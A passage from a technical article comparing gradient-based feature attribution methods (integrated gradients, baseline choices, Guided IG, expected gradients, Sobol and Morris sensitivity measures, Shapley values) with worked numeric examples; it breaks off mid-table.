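The axiom also resolves the temperature example from the first section, where switching from Celsius to kelvins raised the score of gradient times input from 40 to about 586. With IG, the baseline of 0 degrees Celsius becomes 273.15 kelvins, so the input differs from the baseline by 20 on either scale and the score stays at 40. But if the analyst converts the data and leaves the baseline at zero, the baseline becomes absolute zero and the score is again about 586. The axiom covers only shifts and changes of scale. Taking logarithms bends the line between the baseline and the input, so it can change the scores, as it did slightly for the polluted population.

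Other sets of axioms also single out IG. One includes proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to its feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This suits investors who have put different amounts of money into the same fund, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for explaining a model. Another set requires that if the slope in one feature is nowhere greater than the slope in another between the baseline and the input, the first feature's score per unit of change is no greater than the second's.

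Not everyone accepts the axioms. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, applied IG to activations inside networks in its post *Interpretability*. One reader doubted that completeness is worth having and saw no reason to care about slopes at the baseline. Another participant replied that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions. The objection about the baseline has some merit for images. In the Inception V4 example, much of the total attribution builds up while the image is still nearly black, and the network probably never saw such images in training.

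All of these results favor the straight-line path from a given baseline, but they provide no basis for choosing that baseline.

### The path as a second choice

Without the extra axioms, the path is also a choice. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. The Shapley value, another method from game theory, averages over every order in which the features can change one at a time. Whichever feature changes last produces the whole rise, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

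Noise is a practical reason to use a path other than the straight line. IG heat maps, which color each pixel by its score, often show scattered high scores in the background. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces some of this noise to the path. In one of its examples, the output barely changed over the last 70 percent of the line, but the gradients for individual pixels stayed large. The pixels' effects on the output cancelled out, yet each pixel still accumulated a score.

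Their alternative, Guided IG, uses the model's slopes to choose the path. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not reached their final values and moves the 10 percent with slopes closest to zero toward the input. This delays changes to pixels with steep slopes for as long as possible. The scores remain complete because the path still runs from the baseline to the input.

The product x₁·x₂ illustrates the drawback. At the input (1,2), IG gives each feature a score of 1, while Guided IG, moving one feature at a time, gives 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. After the first tiny step, the slope in x₂ is smaller, so x₂ reaches 2 while x₁ is still near zero and the output barely changes. Then x₁ rises and receives the entire score. At the input (2,1), the scores are swapped. Two inputs just on either side of (1,1) can therefore have almost opposite scores, although the function is smooth and its outputs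 there are nearly equal.

Guided IG also violates linearity, the axiom that the scores of a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For the function x₂ alone, the scores at (1,2) are 0 and 2. Adding them to the scores for the product gives 2 and 2. But when x₁·x₂ + x₂ is scored as a single model, the slope in x₁ starts out lower than the slope in x₂, so x₁ moves first and gets 0, and x₂ gets 4. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave this property for further study.

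Guided Integrated Gradients offers some evidence that its path reduces error. The test goes from an image through two random points and back, adds up each pixel's scores from the three legs, and treats zero as the right total. Across 200 images with 50 loops each, Guided IG's mean squared error was about 20–30% of IG's, depending on the network. Zero is a questionable standard, however, because a method that divided each change in output equally among all the pixels would total zero on every loop, even though its heat maps would give every pixel the same score.

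Kapishnikov and colleagues also limit how far the path can stray from the straight line by making it return to the line at fixed points, which they call anchors. Adding anchors brings the scores closer to IG's. They compare their method with an earlier one, Blur IG, which starts from a blurred version of the photograph and sharpens it. They describe Blur IG as needing no baseline, but the blurred image at the start of the path serves as one.

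### How the baseline changes the scores

IG avoids having to choose a single point at which to evaluate the gradient, but it still requires a choice of baseline. The scores depend on that choice, as the product x₁·x₂ showed in the first section, and they do so even for a linear model. In the investment example, the investor has $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. If the baseline is having invested nothing, the scores are $105,000 and $10,000. If the baseline is someone with $99,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the scores are $1,050 and $10,000, which reverses the ranking. The example involves no curvature, interaction or approximation, so improving how a method handles gradients could not make the two rankings agree.

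Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value equals its baseline, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, the method attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar, even though such a level would be fatal.

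In images, the same multiplication means that IG gives no score to pixels that match the baseline color. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no score, even if the network uses them to recognize the animal. Dark gray pixels can get a score, but their small difference from black reduces it. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels.

### Candidate baselines

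Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline that represents the absence of a signal. They argue that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent, and that a black image represents this absence for an object classifier. They note that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but that a black image may give cleaner visualizations of edges.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline of all zeros in place of the embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network. No real sentence corresponds to this input. The paper justifies the choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero would represent a word with no importance. With this baseline, the paper found that a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required had learned to treat the word "charles" as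 a sign of a yes-or-no question. This finding is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that zero is better than another baseline.

Sturmfels and colleagues consider several replacements for a constant color:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to whichever permitted extreme is farther from its actual value. No pixel can match its baseline, but the result resembles a negative of the photograph and so contains a good deal of information about it.
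- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a way that people find intuitive. Pixels that resemble their neighbors hardly change under blurring, so smooth surfaces get low scores and edges get high ones.
- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value. Some pixels will match their baselines by chance, and another draw would give a somewhat different heat map.
- Gaussian noise adds random amounts to the photograph's own values, and the analyst has to choose how large these amounts are.

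Random baselines lead naturally to averaging over many draws, or over training images, which the next section discusses.

The mean of the data is another common baseline, particularly for tabular data. The scores then explain why the model's output for a case differs from its output for the average case. But the average case may not match any real case, and its output may differ from the average output. For example, if the model is x₁·x₂ and half the inputs are (0,0) and half are (2,2), the output at the mean input (1,1) is 1, but the mean output is 2. The scores therefore don't explain how far a prediction is from the average prediction.

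Another approach is to choose the baseline by its output. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. Completeness then makes the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself, so the reader can interpret them without considering the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a near-zero output is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope could make the network's score for "elephant" zero. With that picture as the baseline, the explanation of an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope.

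Many inputs can have a neutral output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, give the example of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and warn that choosing any one of these as the baseline might make the attribution incomplete or biased. The example does not support this warning well, because IG is complete from every baseline and, with only one feature, gives the same score from all three. The product x₁·x₂ better shows why the choice matters. The baselines (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) all give an output of zero, but for the input (1,1) they produce scores of (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 0), respectively.

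### Measured differences between baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. They removed pixels in order of score, highest first, and measured how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that resembling the method of removal helps a baseline do well on the test.

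In a second test, they removed a box around the center of mass of each heat map. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores. They suggested this is because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, where a box placed using random scores also tends to fall. They drew no conclusion about which baseline is best.

Kapishnikov and colleagues varied the baseline and the path together. They used a black baseline, black and white baselines with the results averaged, and two random images with the results averaged. They tested these on 3,965 photographs from ImageNet, 5,000 from Open Images and 165 retinal images from screening for diabetic eye disease. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random pixel inside the region marked by human annotators has a higher score than a random pixel outside it, so random scores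 would give 0.5.

| Images | Method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Open Images | IG | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Open Images | Guided IG, no anchors | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Open Images | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.617 |
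| Retinal | IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retinal | Guided IG, no anchors | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retinal | Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

For IG, the two random images were the best of the three baselines on both sets of everyday photographs and the worst on the retinal images, so a baseline that works well on one kind of image may not work well on another. The choice of baseline changed IG's AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 on each set. Changing the path had larger effects. With a black baseline, switching to Guided IG without anchors raised the AUC by 0.06 on ImageNet and 0.07 on Open Images, but lowered it by 0.21 on the retinal images.

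The AUC depends only on the order of the pixels, so these differences show that the rankings changed, but not by how much, because two very different rankings can have the same AUC. Agreement with annotators also does not establish that the scores describe the network. An edge detector, which ignores the network, scored 0.606 on Open Images, better than IG with any of the three baselines. And a network may rely on context outside the marked object, as Sundararajan and colleagues found with the leaf around a butterfly.

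Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, look for baselines close to the input. They object that IG's scores can disagree with the slopes at the input. Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ while both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. IG with a zero baseline gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Yang and colleagues call this misleading because x₁ matters three times as much as x₂ in the region that contains both inputs.

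Whether it is misleading depends on whether one wants to explain the whole rise from 0 to 6 or the effect of small changes around the input. The scores of 2.5 and 3.5 correctly divide the rise, most of which took place where x₂ had the steeper slope. The ratio of three to one describes the effect of small changes. Using only baselines from the input's linear region would recover that ratio but also bring back saturation, as in the example at the start of this section, where every baseline above 1 gives x a score of zero.

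Their practical method is less strict. It groups the training images by the network's outputs, finds the group to which the input belongs, and integrates along straight lines from representative images in that group. Despite its name, then, local path integration changes the baselines and keeps IG's path. Yang and colleagues tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by inserting the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how much of the output they restored. Higher values are better:

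| Baselines | VGG-16 network | ResNet-34 network |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.425 | 0.489 |
| Random training images | 0.443 | 0.526 |
| Training images from the same group | 0.487 | 0.547 |

The last two rows both use 20 baselines per image, so the gain between them comes from choosing similar images rather than from averaging. Yang and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels from the input and in which lower scores are better. On ResNet-34, the plain gradient scored 0.175 and their method, local path integration, scored 0.257. This contradicts their claim that their method consistently outperforms all the others.

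### Should there be a standard baseline?

Some researchers regard the freedom to choose a baseline as a defect and propose a single fixed baseline instead. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for an input of all zeros. They compare the baseline to the reference needed to describe a car's speed, which is the ground by default. For images, they consider black the corresponding default because people and models both work from pixel values, which start at zero.

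The baseline should be an input rather than a chosen output. For example, an object detector produces class scores and the coordinates of boxes around objects, even for a black image. Finding an input that makes all these outputs zero is close to impossible, but it is easy to feed in a black image and use its outputs as the reference for the scores.

A fixed baseline makes results from different studies comparable and prevents an analyst from trying several baselines and publishing the most convenient ranking. The analogy with speed supports adopting such a convention, but it doesn't show that any one baseline is uniquely correct. A driver who wants to know how fast she is closing on the car ahead needs that car as the reference. The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the input is preprocessed. Many image classifiers subtract an average color from every pixel before the first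 layer, so an input of zeros represents a dull gray picture rather than a black one.

Constructing baselines by a rule still leaves a choice to make. Liu and colleagues make a set of baselines by mixing parts of the input with a default image, but the default varies with the task. Apollo Research considered zero and the mean as baselines for activations inside a network and concluded that it had no principled way to choose.

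The opposing view is that the baseline is part of the question. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey describe the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?" and hold that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They ask researchers to report these assumptions along with the scores. The investment example supports them because the two rankings answer different questions about the same investor, and making one baseline standard would leave one of those questions unanswered.

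This position works best where the comparison has a meaning outside the model. A doctor can compare a patient's blood sugar with a healthy level, and an ecologist can compare a polluted population with a control. A single pixel has no such reference value, and a reader who sees a heat map of a killer whale may not realize that the black baseline ruled out any attribution to the animal's black skin. An analyst who wants to know whether the network uses that skin needs a baseline in which it has another color.

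## Averaging over many reference points

When no single baseline is clearly right, an analyst can average the scores from many baselines. The result still explains one prediction, whereas engineers and climate modelers average to learn how much each input matters over the whole range of conditions that a model covers. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) treats these as separate problems. A feature that matters a great deal for one can matter little for the other.

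### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average IG scores over baselines from the training data. They call the result expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))]

Here E is the average over random draws of a baseline x′ from the data and a number t between 0 and 1, which picks a point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. For each draw, the analyst computes the gradient at that point and multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's change from the baseline to the input. Each draw uses a new baseline and a new point, so the analyst doesn't have to compute gradients along the whole line for each baseline. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for each of their heat maps of small images.

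Expected gradients scores sum to the prediction minus the average output over the baselines. Using the mean of the data as the baseline can miss this difference. In the previous section's example, the model is x₁·x₂ and half the inputs are (0,0) and half are (2,2), so the average output is 2. For the input (1,1), IG from the mean input gives both features 0, because the mean input is also (1,1). Expected gradients averages each feature's scores of 1/2 from (0,0) and −3/2 from (2,2) to get −1/2. The two features' scores sum to −1, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average output of 2.

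Random draws add some noise. In this example, a single draw gives a score between −2 and 1, and an average of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.1.

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with 18 benchmarks, which keep or remove features according to their scores and measure the effect. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of them, usually by about 2 percent and at most by 7 percent. They report a p-value of 0.00007, which assumes 18 independent trials. But the benchmarks are variations on one procedure, differing in which features they keep or remove and how they fill in the removed ones, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The plain gradient did far worse than both methods, and on the 12 benchmarks that separate positive from negative scores, it did about as well as random scores.

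The method was mainly meant to make scores quick enough to compute while training a network. One draw per training example is enough, and a penalty on the scores can then push the network to rely on fewer features, for example. When Erion and colleagues trained networks on the records of only 100 patients to predict ten-year survival, the networks predicted better with a penalty on expected gradients than with one on plain gradients. That is a good reason to use the method in training, but it doesn't test whether the scores for a particular patient are right.

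### Weighting the baselines

Expected gradients counts every baseline equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some baselines give noisy scores and should count for less. Their method takes a weighted average over a fixed set of baselines:

WGᵢ(x) = Σₖ wₖ · IGᵢ(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The weights wₖ sum to 1. To set them, the method masks the image's pixels in order of their scores, separately for each baseline, and counts how many it must mask to halve the network's output. Baselines with lower counts get larger weights.

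Tran and colleagues used six baselines: a black image, a white one, one in the photograph's median color, one in the average color of its corners, and two of random noise. They compared their weights with equal weights on seven image classifiers:

| Measure (average of seven networks) | Equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Output left as top pixels are masked (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.043 |
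| Overlap with the annotated object (higher is better) | 0.407 | 0.455 |
| Seconds per image | 0.60 | 3.45 |

The weighted version did better on both measures for every network, but the first result is partly circular. The weights favor baselines whose scores do well when pixels are masked, and the test also masks pixels. The overlap test avoids this problem but, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, it measures agreement with annotators rather than what the network uses. They call the equal-weight average "expected gradients", although its baselines are hand-picked colors and noise rather than training images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weighting beats the method Erion and colleagues proposed.

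Weighting also makes the reference differ from image to image. The scores sum to the prediction minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs, so two images with the same prediction can have different totals. For the product of two features, changing the weights on the baselines (0,0) and (2,2) from equal to 3/4 and 1/4 changes each feature's score at (1,1) from −1/2 to 0. The local path integration of Yang and colleagues takes this further by using only training images from the input's own group, which in effect gives all the others a weight of zero.

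### The Morris method

Global sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain inputs are responsible for the uncertainty in a model's output. People often use it with slow simulations of rivers, climates or machines to find out which inputs they can safely ignore. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys the methods that do this with derivatives.

The statistician Max Morris proposed one of the averaging methods that require the fewest model runs. The analyst picks a random starting point, raises one feature by a step Δ, and divides the change in output by Δ. Morris called this ratio, which is a slope over a finite step, an elementary effect. The analyst does the same for each feature, repeats this from other starting points, and records the mean and standard deviation of each feature's effects. With R starting points and d features, the method takes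 R(d + 1) model runs, so ten starting points and ten features take 110 runs.

For x₁·x₂, raising x₁ by Δ raises the output by Δ·x₂, so the elementary effect of x₁ is x₂. If the starting points cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the effects have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29.

The mean measures the feature's overall influence. In a linear model, a feature has the same effect everywhere, so a standard deviation above zero means that the effect changes with the starting point. In the product, it changes because x₁ interacts with x₂. But an analyst who sees only the mean and standard deviation can't tell interaction from curvature in a single feature. The function x₁²/2 depends only on x₁ and has a slope of x₁, so with small steps its effects also have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29.

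### Sobol indices

Ilya Sobol devised indices that do separate the two. They divide the variance of the output among the features and their combinations, assuming that the features vary independently. Averaging the output over all the other features gives one average for each value of x₁, and the main index of x₁ is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance V.

For the product with both features uniform between 0 and 1:

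- The output has a mean of 1/4 and a variance V of 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144.
- At a fixed x₁, the average output is x₁/2, which has a variance of 1/48 = 3/144. The same holds for x₂.
- The remaining 1/144 is the variance due to the interaction.

The indices are therefore 3/7 for x₁, 3/7 for x₂ and 1/7 for their interaction. For x₁²/2, the main index of x₁ is 1, so the indices distinguish an interaction from a nonlinear effect of x₁ alone, which the Morris numbers could not do.

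In the first section, the entire rise from (0,0) to (1,1) was interaction because neither factor had an effect while the other was at zero. Sobol's division measures each factor's effect while the other varies around its average of 1/2, so most of the variation counts as separate effects and the interaction's share is only 1/7. The symmetric analysis in ecology shrank interactions for the same reason.

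A feature's total index is the sum of every share that involves it. For x₁ it is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The total indices of the two features sum to 8/7 because each includes the interaction. Analysts use the total index to decide which inputs to ignore, since an input with a total index near zero has almost no effect, alone or in combination with others. However, estimating the indices accurately can take more runs than is practical with a slow simulation.

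### A bound from derivatives

Sobol and Kucherenko proved that slopes limit how large the total index can be. For independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1:

Sᵢ(total) ≤ νᵢ / (π²V), where νᵢ is the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The average is over the whole input range. For the product, the slope in x₁ is x₂, so the average squared slope is 1/3. The bound on the total index is (1/3) / (π² · 7/144) ≈ 0.69, above the true value of 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

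The interaction enters the proof through u, which is the output minus its average over x₁. For the product, u = (x₁ − 1/2)·x₂. This function contains everything in the output that depends on x₁, including the interactions, and its variance divided by V is the total index. It has the same slope in x₁ as the original function. By the Poincaré inequality, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean of zero has a mean square of at most 1/π² times its mean squared slope. Applying this to u at each value of the other features, and then averaging over those values, gives the bound.

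Slopes taken over the whole range reflect interaction effects, even though the slopes at one point may not. For the product x₁x₂, both slopes are zero at (0,0). Across the square, the slope in x₁ changes with x₂, and the average squared slope includes that change.

Half a cosine wave meets the Poincaré inequality exactly, whereas the product is a straight line in x₁, so the bound comes out 22 percent too high. Kucherenko and Iooss also give a second bound, which multiplies the squared slope by x₁(1 − x₁)/2 before averaging and omits the π². For any function that is linear in x₁, this bound is exact, and for the product it gives 4/7. (They add that the main and total indices are equal for such functions. The product is a counterexample, with 3/7 and 4/7.)

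Neither bound shows how much of the total index comes from interaction. Kucherenko and Iooss describe an inequality that bounds the interaction using the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂. For the product, this derivative is 1 everywhere, and the inequality limits the interaction's share of the output variance to about 0.21. The true share is 1/7, or about 0.14. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012), Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues extended the bound on the total index to a broad class of other input distributions.

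The bounds are most useful for identifying unimportant features. In a standard test function with eight features, the four least important each have a total index of 0.000105 and a bound of 0.00051, so an analyst could safely fix them at constant values. The most important feature has a total index of 0.788 and a bound of 3.828, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1.

Ranking the important features by their squared slopes is riskier. In the function x₁ + sin(20πx₂)/10, the second term oscillates rapidly but stays within 0.1 of zero. The feature x₂ accounts for only 6 percent of the variance, yet its mean squared slope is about 20 times that of x₁. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings by squared slope and by contribution to variance can differ greatly for highly nonlinear models.

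Gradient-based attribution is attractive because it is fast. Backward differentiation, the technique behind a network's backward pass, finds all the slopes at a point with at most four to six times the computation of one run, however many features there are.

### The distribution is also a reference

Averaging replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a distribution. For a linear model, expected gradients gives exactly the same scores as IG with the distribution's mean as the baseline. In the investment example, comparing the investor with a different group of people can therefore reverse the ranking of the two investments, just as changing the single baseline did. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the choice of distribution changes the character of attributions as well as their size. *FRInGe* (2026) describes averaging and weighting as ways to mitigate dependence on the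 baseline. Although a single odd baseline can no longer determine the scores, they still depend on the population from which the baselines are drawn.

The Sobol indices depend on the assumed ranges in the same way. If an engineer halves the range of one input, that input will usually account for less of the variance, even though the model is unchanged.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a model's output is x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The slope in x₁ is x₂ and the slope in x₂ is x₁, so both slopes average zero. An analyst who looked only at average slopes would discard both features, even though together they produce all the variation in the output. Their main indices are zero, and the index for their interaction is 1.

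Averaging the absolute values of the slopes gives each feature about 0.8 instead of 0. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) credits this fix to Campolongo and colleagues. Squaring the slopes before averaging also works. For a normally distributed feature, the bound on the total index uses the feature's variance in place of 1/π². Here the bound is 1 for each feature, which equals the total index.

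Expected gradients can't use this fix without losing completeness, because its scores must keep their signs to sum to the right total. With weights of 3/4 on the baseline (0,0) and 1/4 on (2,2), each feature of the product scored 0 at the input (1,1). Zero is the correct share of the difference between the prediction and the weighted average output, because the two are equal. But a reader could easily conclude that the features are irrelevant, when each scores 1/2 from one baseline and −3/2 from the other. Reporting the spread of scores across baselines would show that the zero comes from cancellation.

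### Inputs that never occur

Sobol's division and the bound assume independent features, but real features are often correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 2, independent sampling also produces (0,2) and (2,0), which never occur. The indices are then 1/3 for each feature and 1/3 for the interaction, and the calculated variance is 3 instead of the true 4. In a medical model, the same procedure could pair a large adult's weight with a toddler's height.

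Expected gradients samples whole training examples as baselines, so the baselines are realistic. The points between a baseline and the input may be unrealistic, such as a blend of two photographs. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain a model's gradients outside the region where the data lie, so scores from such points may reflect arbitrary behavior.

One remedy is to average only over real examples that share some of the input's values, but this can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this for a Shapley method with the model y², which does not use a second feature, x. The explained input is x = 5, y = 5, while nearly all other examples have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and the average output is 2.5. Either x or y alone identifies the unusual input, so the method splits the difference of 22.5 equally and gives x a score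 of 11.25. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but received nonzero scores.

An analyst therefore has to choose between testing the model on unrealistic inputs and giving credit to features that are merely correlated with the ones it uses. Unrealistic inputs seem the lesser problem when the goal is to find out what the model computes, as long as the analyst checks how far the sampled inputs are from the data.

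### The case against changing one factor at a time

Instead of averaging over reference points, many modelers set every input to a standard value and change one input at a time, resetting each before changing the next. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is wrong for most models, and makes the same criticism of using derivatives at a single point.

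Their argument is geometric. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the standard values are in the middle, changing one input at a time never reaches a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. All the points visited lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube of possible inputs. The ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25 percent with ten.

Which combinations the design leaves out matters more than the volume figure, since no finite set of runs fills any volume. For the product, starting from (1/2, 1/2), raising either factor alone to 1 adds 1/4 to the output. Adding both effects to the starting output of 1/4 predicts 3/4 at (1,1), where the true output is 1. Starting from (0,0) is worse, because raising either factor alone leaves the output at 0, so both appear irrelevant.

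Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. They found that 34 percent used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41 percent used global methods, while the rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. Fewer than a tenth had a clearly linear model, the case in which Saltelli and colleagues accept that slopes at one point are enough. They suggest that researchers use one-at-a-time analysis because a change in one input is easy to interpret, extreme combinations of inputs can crash a simulation, and a full analysis may show an embarrassingly wide range of possible results.

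They object to measuring slopes at a single location, not to using derivatives. They count the Morris method and averages of squared slopes as global methods, because both sample slopes throughout the input range. They also limit their argument to one use of sensitivity analysis: dividing the uncertainty in an output among the inputs.

A single gradient can still answer a local question exactly. Someone at the point (0.1, 0.9) who can make one small improvement should raise x₁, because the slope there is 0.9 in x₁ and only 0.1 in x₂. The Sobol indices rate the two factors as equal, which is true over the whole square but doesn't help this person choose between them.

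The reply applies less widely than it may seem to, because many questions about a single case are not local in this sense. For example, we might ask why a polluted population is shrinking while a clean one grows. This question concerns two particular populations, but their rates differ by a lot and the effects of those rates overlap. Neither the slopes at one of the two points nor an average over all possible populations can describe that overlap.

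## How gradient scores divide interactions among single features

As the product in the first section showed, first-order scores ignore joint effects of this kind when the slopes are taken at the baseline, but gradient times input can count a joint effect more than once. IG and Shapley values count it exactly once, but they divide it among the scores of the single features, where a reader can't see it. People often say that gradient methods ignore joint effects, which is true only of the first of these scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026), for instance, describes attributions based on gradients or game theory as limited to the influence of single features, without their joint effects.

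### One function, five sets of scores

Baniecki and colleagues compare interaction methods on a function that also separates these cases:

f = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

The baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,1). Changing x₁ alone raises the output by 1, changing x₂ alone does nothing, and changing both raises it by 2. The interaction is therefore 1.

The slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂² and the slope in x₂ is 2·x₁·x₂. At the baseline the slopes are 1 and 0, so the first-order scores are (1, 0) and omit the interaction. At the input both slopes are 2, so gradient times input gives (2, 2), which sums to twice the true change. On the straight line between the two points, both features equal t, which runs from 0 to 1. The slopes there are 1 + t² and 2t², and their averages, 4/3 and 2/3, are the IG scores.

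The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features can switch from baseline to input. If x₁ switches first, each feature gets 1. If x₂ switches first, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 2. The averages are 3/2 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

Occlusion instead starts at the input, resets one feature at a time to its baseline value, and records how far the output falls. Resetting x₁ lowers the output by 2, and resetting x₂ lowers it by 1.

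| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Times the interaction is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| IG | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

Deng and colleagues classify gradient times input differently. According to one of their theorems, it keeps only each feature's first-order term and drops all interactions. But their Taylor terms use derivatives at the baseline, while gradient times input uses derivatives at the input, so the theorem describes the first row of the table, not the second.

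Gradient times input can overcount an interaction, but it can also miss one completely when the output saturates. If the output is x₁·x₂ capped at 1, both slopes are zero at the input (2,2), so both features score zero.

### Why IG follows the powers

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁·x₂². Take one whose features have the powers m₁, m₂ and so on, with a total of M, and let T be its value at the input. With a baseline of zero, a point on the straight line is t times the input. The slope in feature i at that point, multiplied by the feature's change, is

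mᵢ · t^(M−1) · T

This formula covers all three gradient methods in the table:

- At the baseline, t is 0, and every score is zero unless the monomial is a single feature to the first power.
- At the input, t is 1, and feature i gets mᵢ·T. The scores sum to M times the true value.
- IG averages over t. The average of t^(M−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/M, so feature i gets the fraction mᵢ/M of T.

In the example, the interaction x₁·x₂² has powers 1 and 2, so IG gives one third of it to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. The separate term of 1 also goes to x₁.

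The formula also explains why no single evaluation point works for every model. The scores sum correctly only where M·t^(M−1) equals 1. This point is the midpoint for a product of two features, 0.58 of the way to the input for a monomial with a total power of 3, and 0.77 of the way for a total power of 10. A model that contains all three terms would need a different point for each.

With another baseline, the rule applies to powers of the changes from that baseline. For the baseline (0,1), let u₁ and u₂ be the changes in x₁ and x₂. The example function is then 2u₁ + 2u₁u₂ + u₁u₂². Part of the original interaction is now a separate effect of x₁. Since x₂ does not change between (0,1) and (1,1), x₁ gets the entire 2.

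A smooth model is a sum of such monomials if its Taylor series at the baseline converges as far as the input. IG is linear, so it divides each monomial according to the rule and adds up the results. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that IG is the only linear method that divides monomials this way and whose scores for longer and longer Taylor polynomials approach its scores for the model. They apply this result to networks with smooth units such as sigmoids, but the Taylor series of a sigmoid at 0 diverges for inputs beyond π in either direction, so dividing the model term by term doesn't work for all such networks.

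### Why Shapley values split equally

In a pure interaction, the output stays at its baseline value as long as any member of the group is at its baseline. When features switch from baseline to input one at a time, the last member to switch produces the whole effect and gets all the credit. Each member comes last in the same fraction of the orders, so each gets an equal share. The powers don't affect these shares, because the calculation uses only each feature's baseline and input values.

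The Shapley value and IG can divide an interaction very differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at the input (2,2), where the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output and IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁. They call the equal split "intuitively incorrect", which seems too strong. Lowering x₁ by 1 percent cuts the output by 63 percent, while lowering x₂ by 1 percent cuts it by only 1 percent, which supports IG's split. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so in that respect the two are equally important.

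Sundararajan and Najmi use the cube of a sum, (x₁ + x₂)³, at the input (5,1). IG gives scores of 180 and 36, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Expanding the cube shows where the difference comes from:

| Term | Value | IG share of x₁ | Shapley share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
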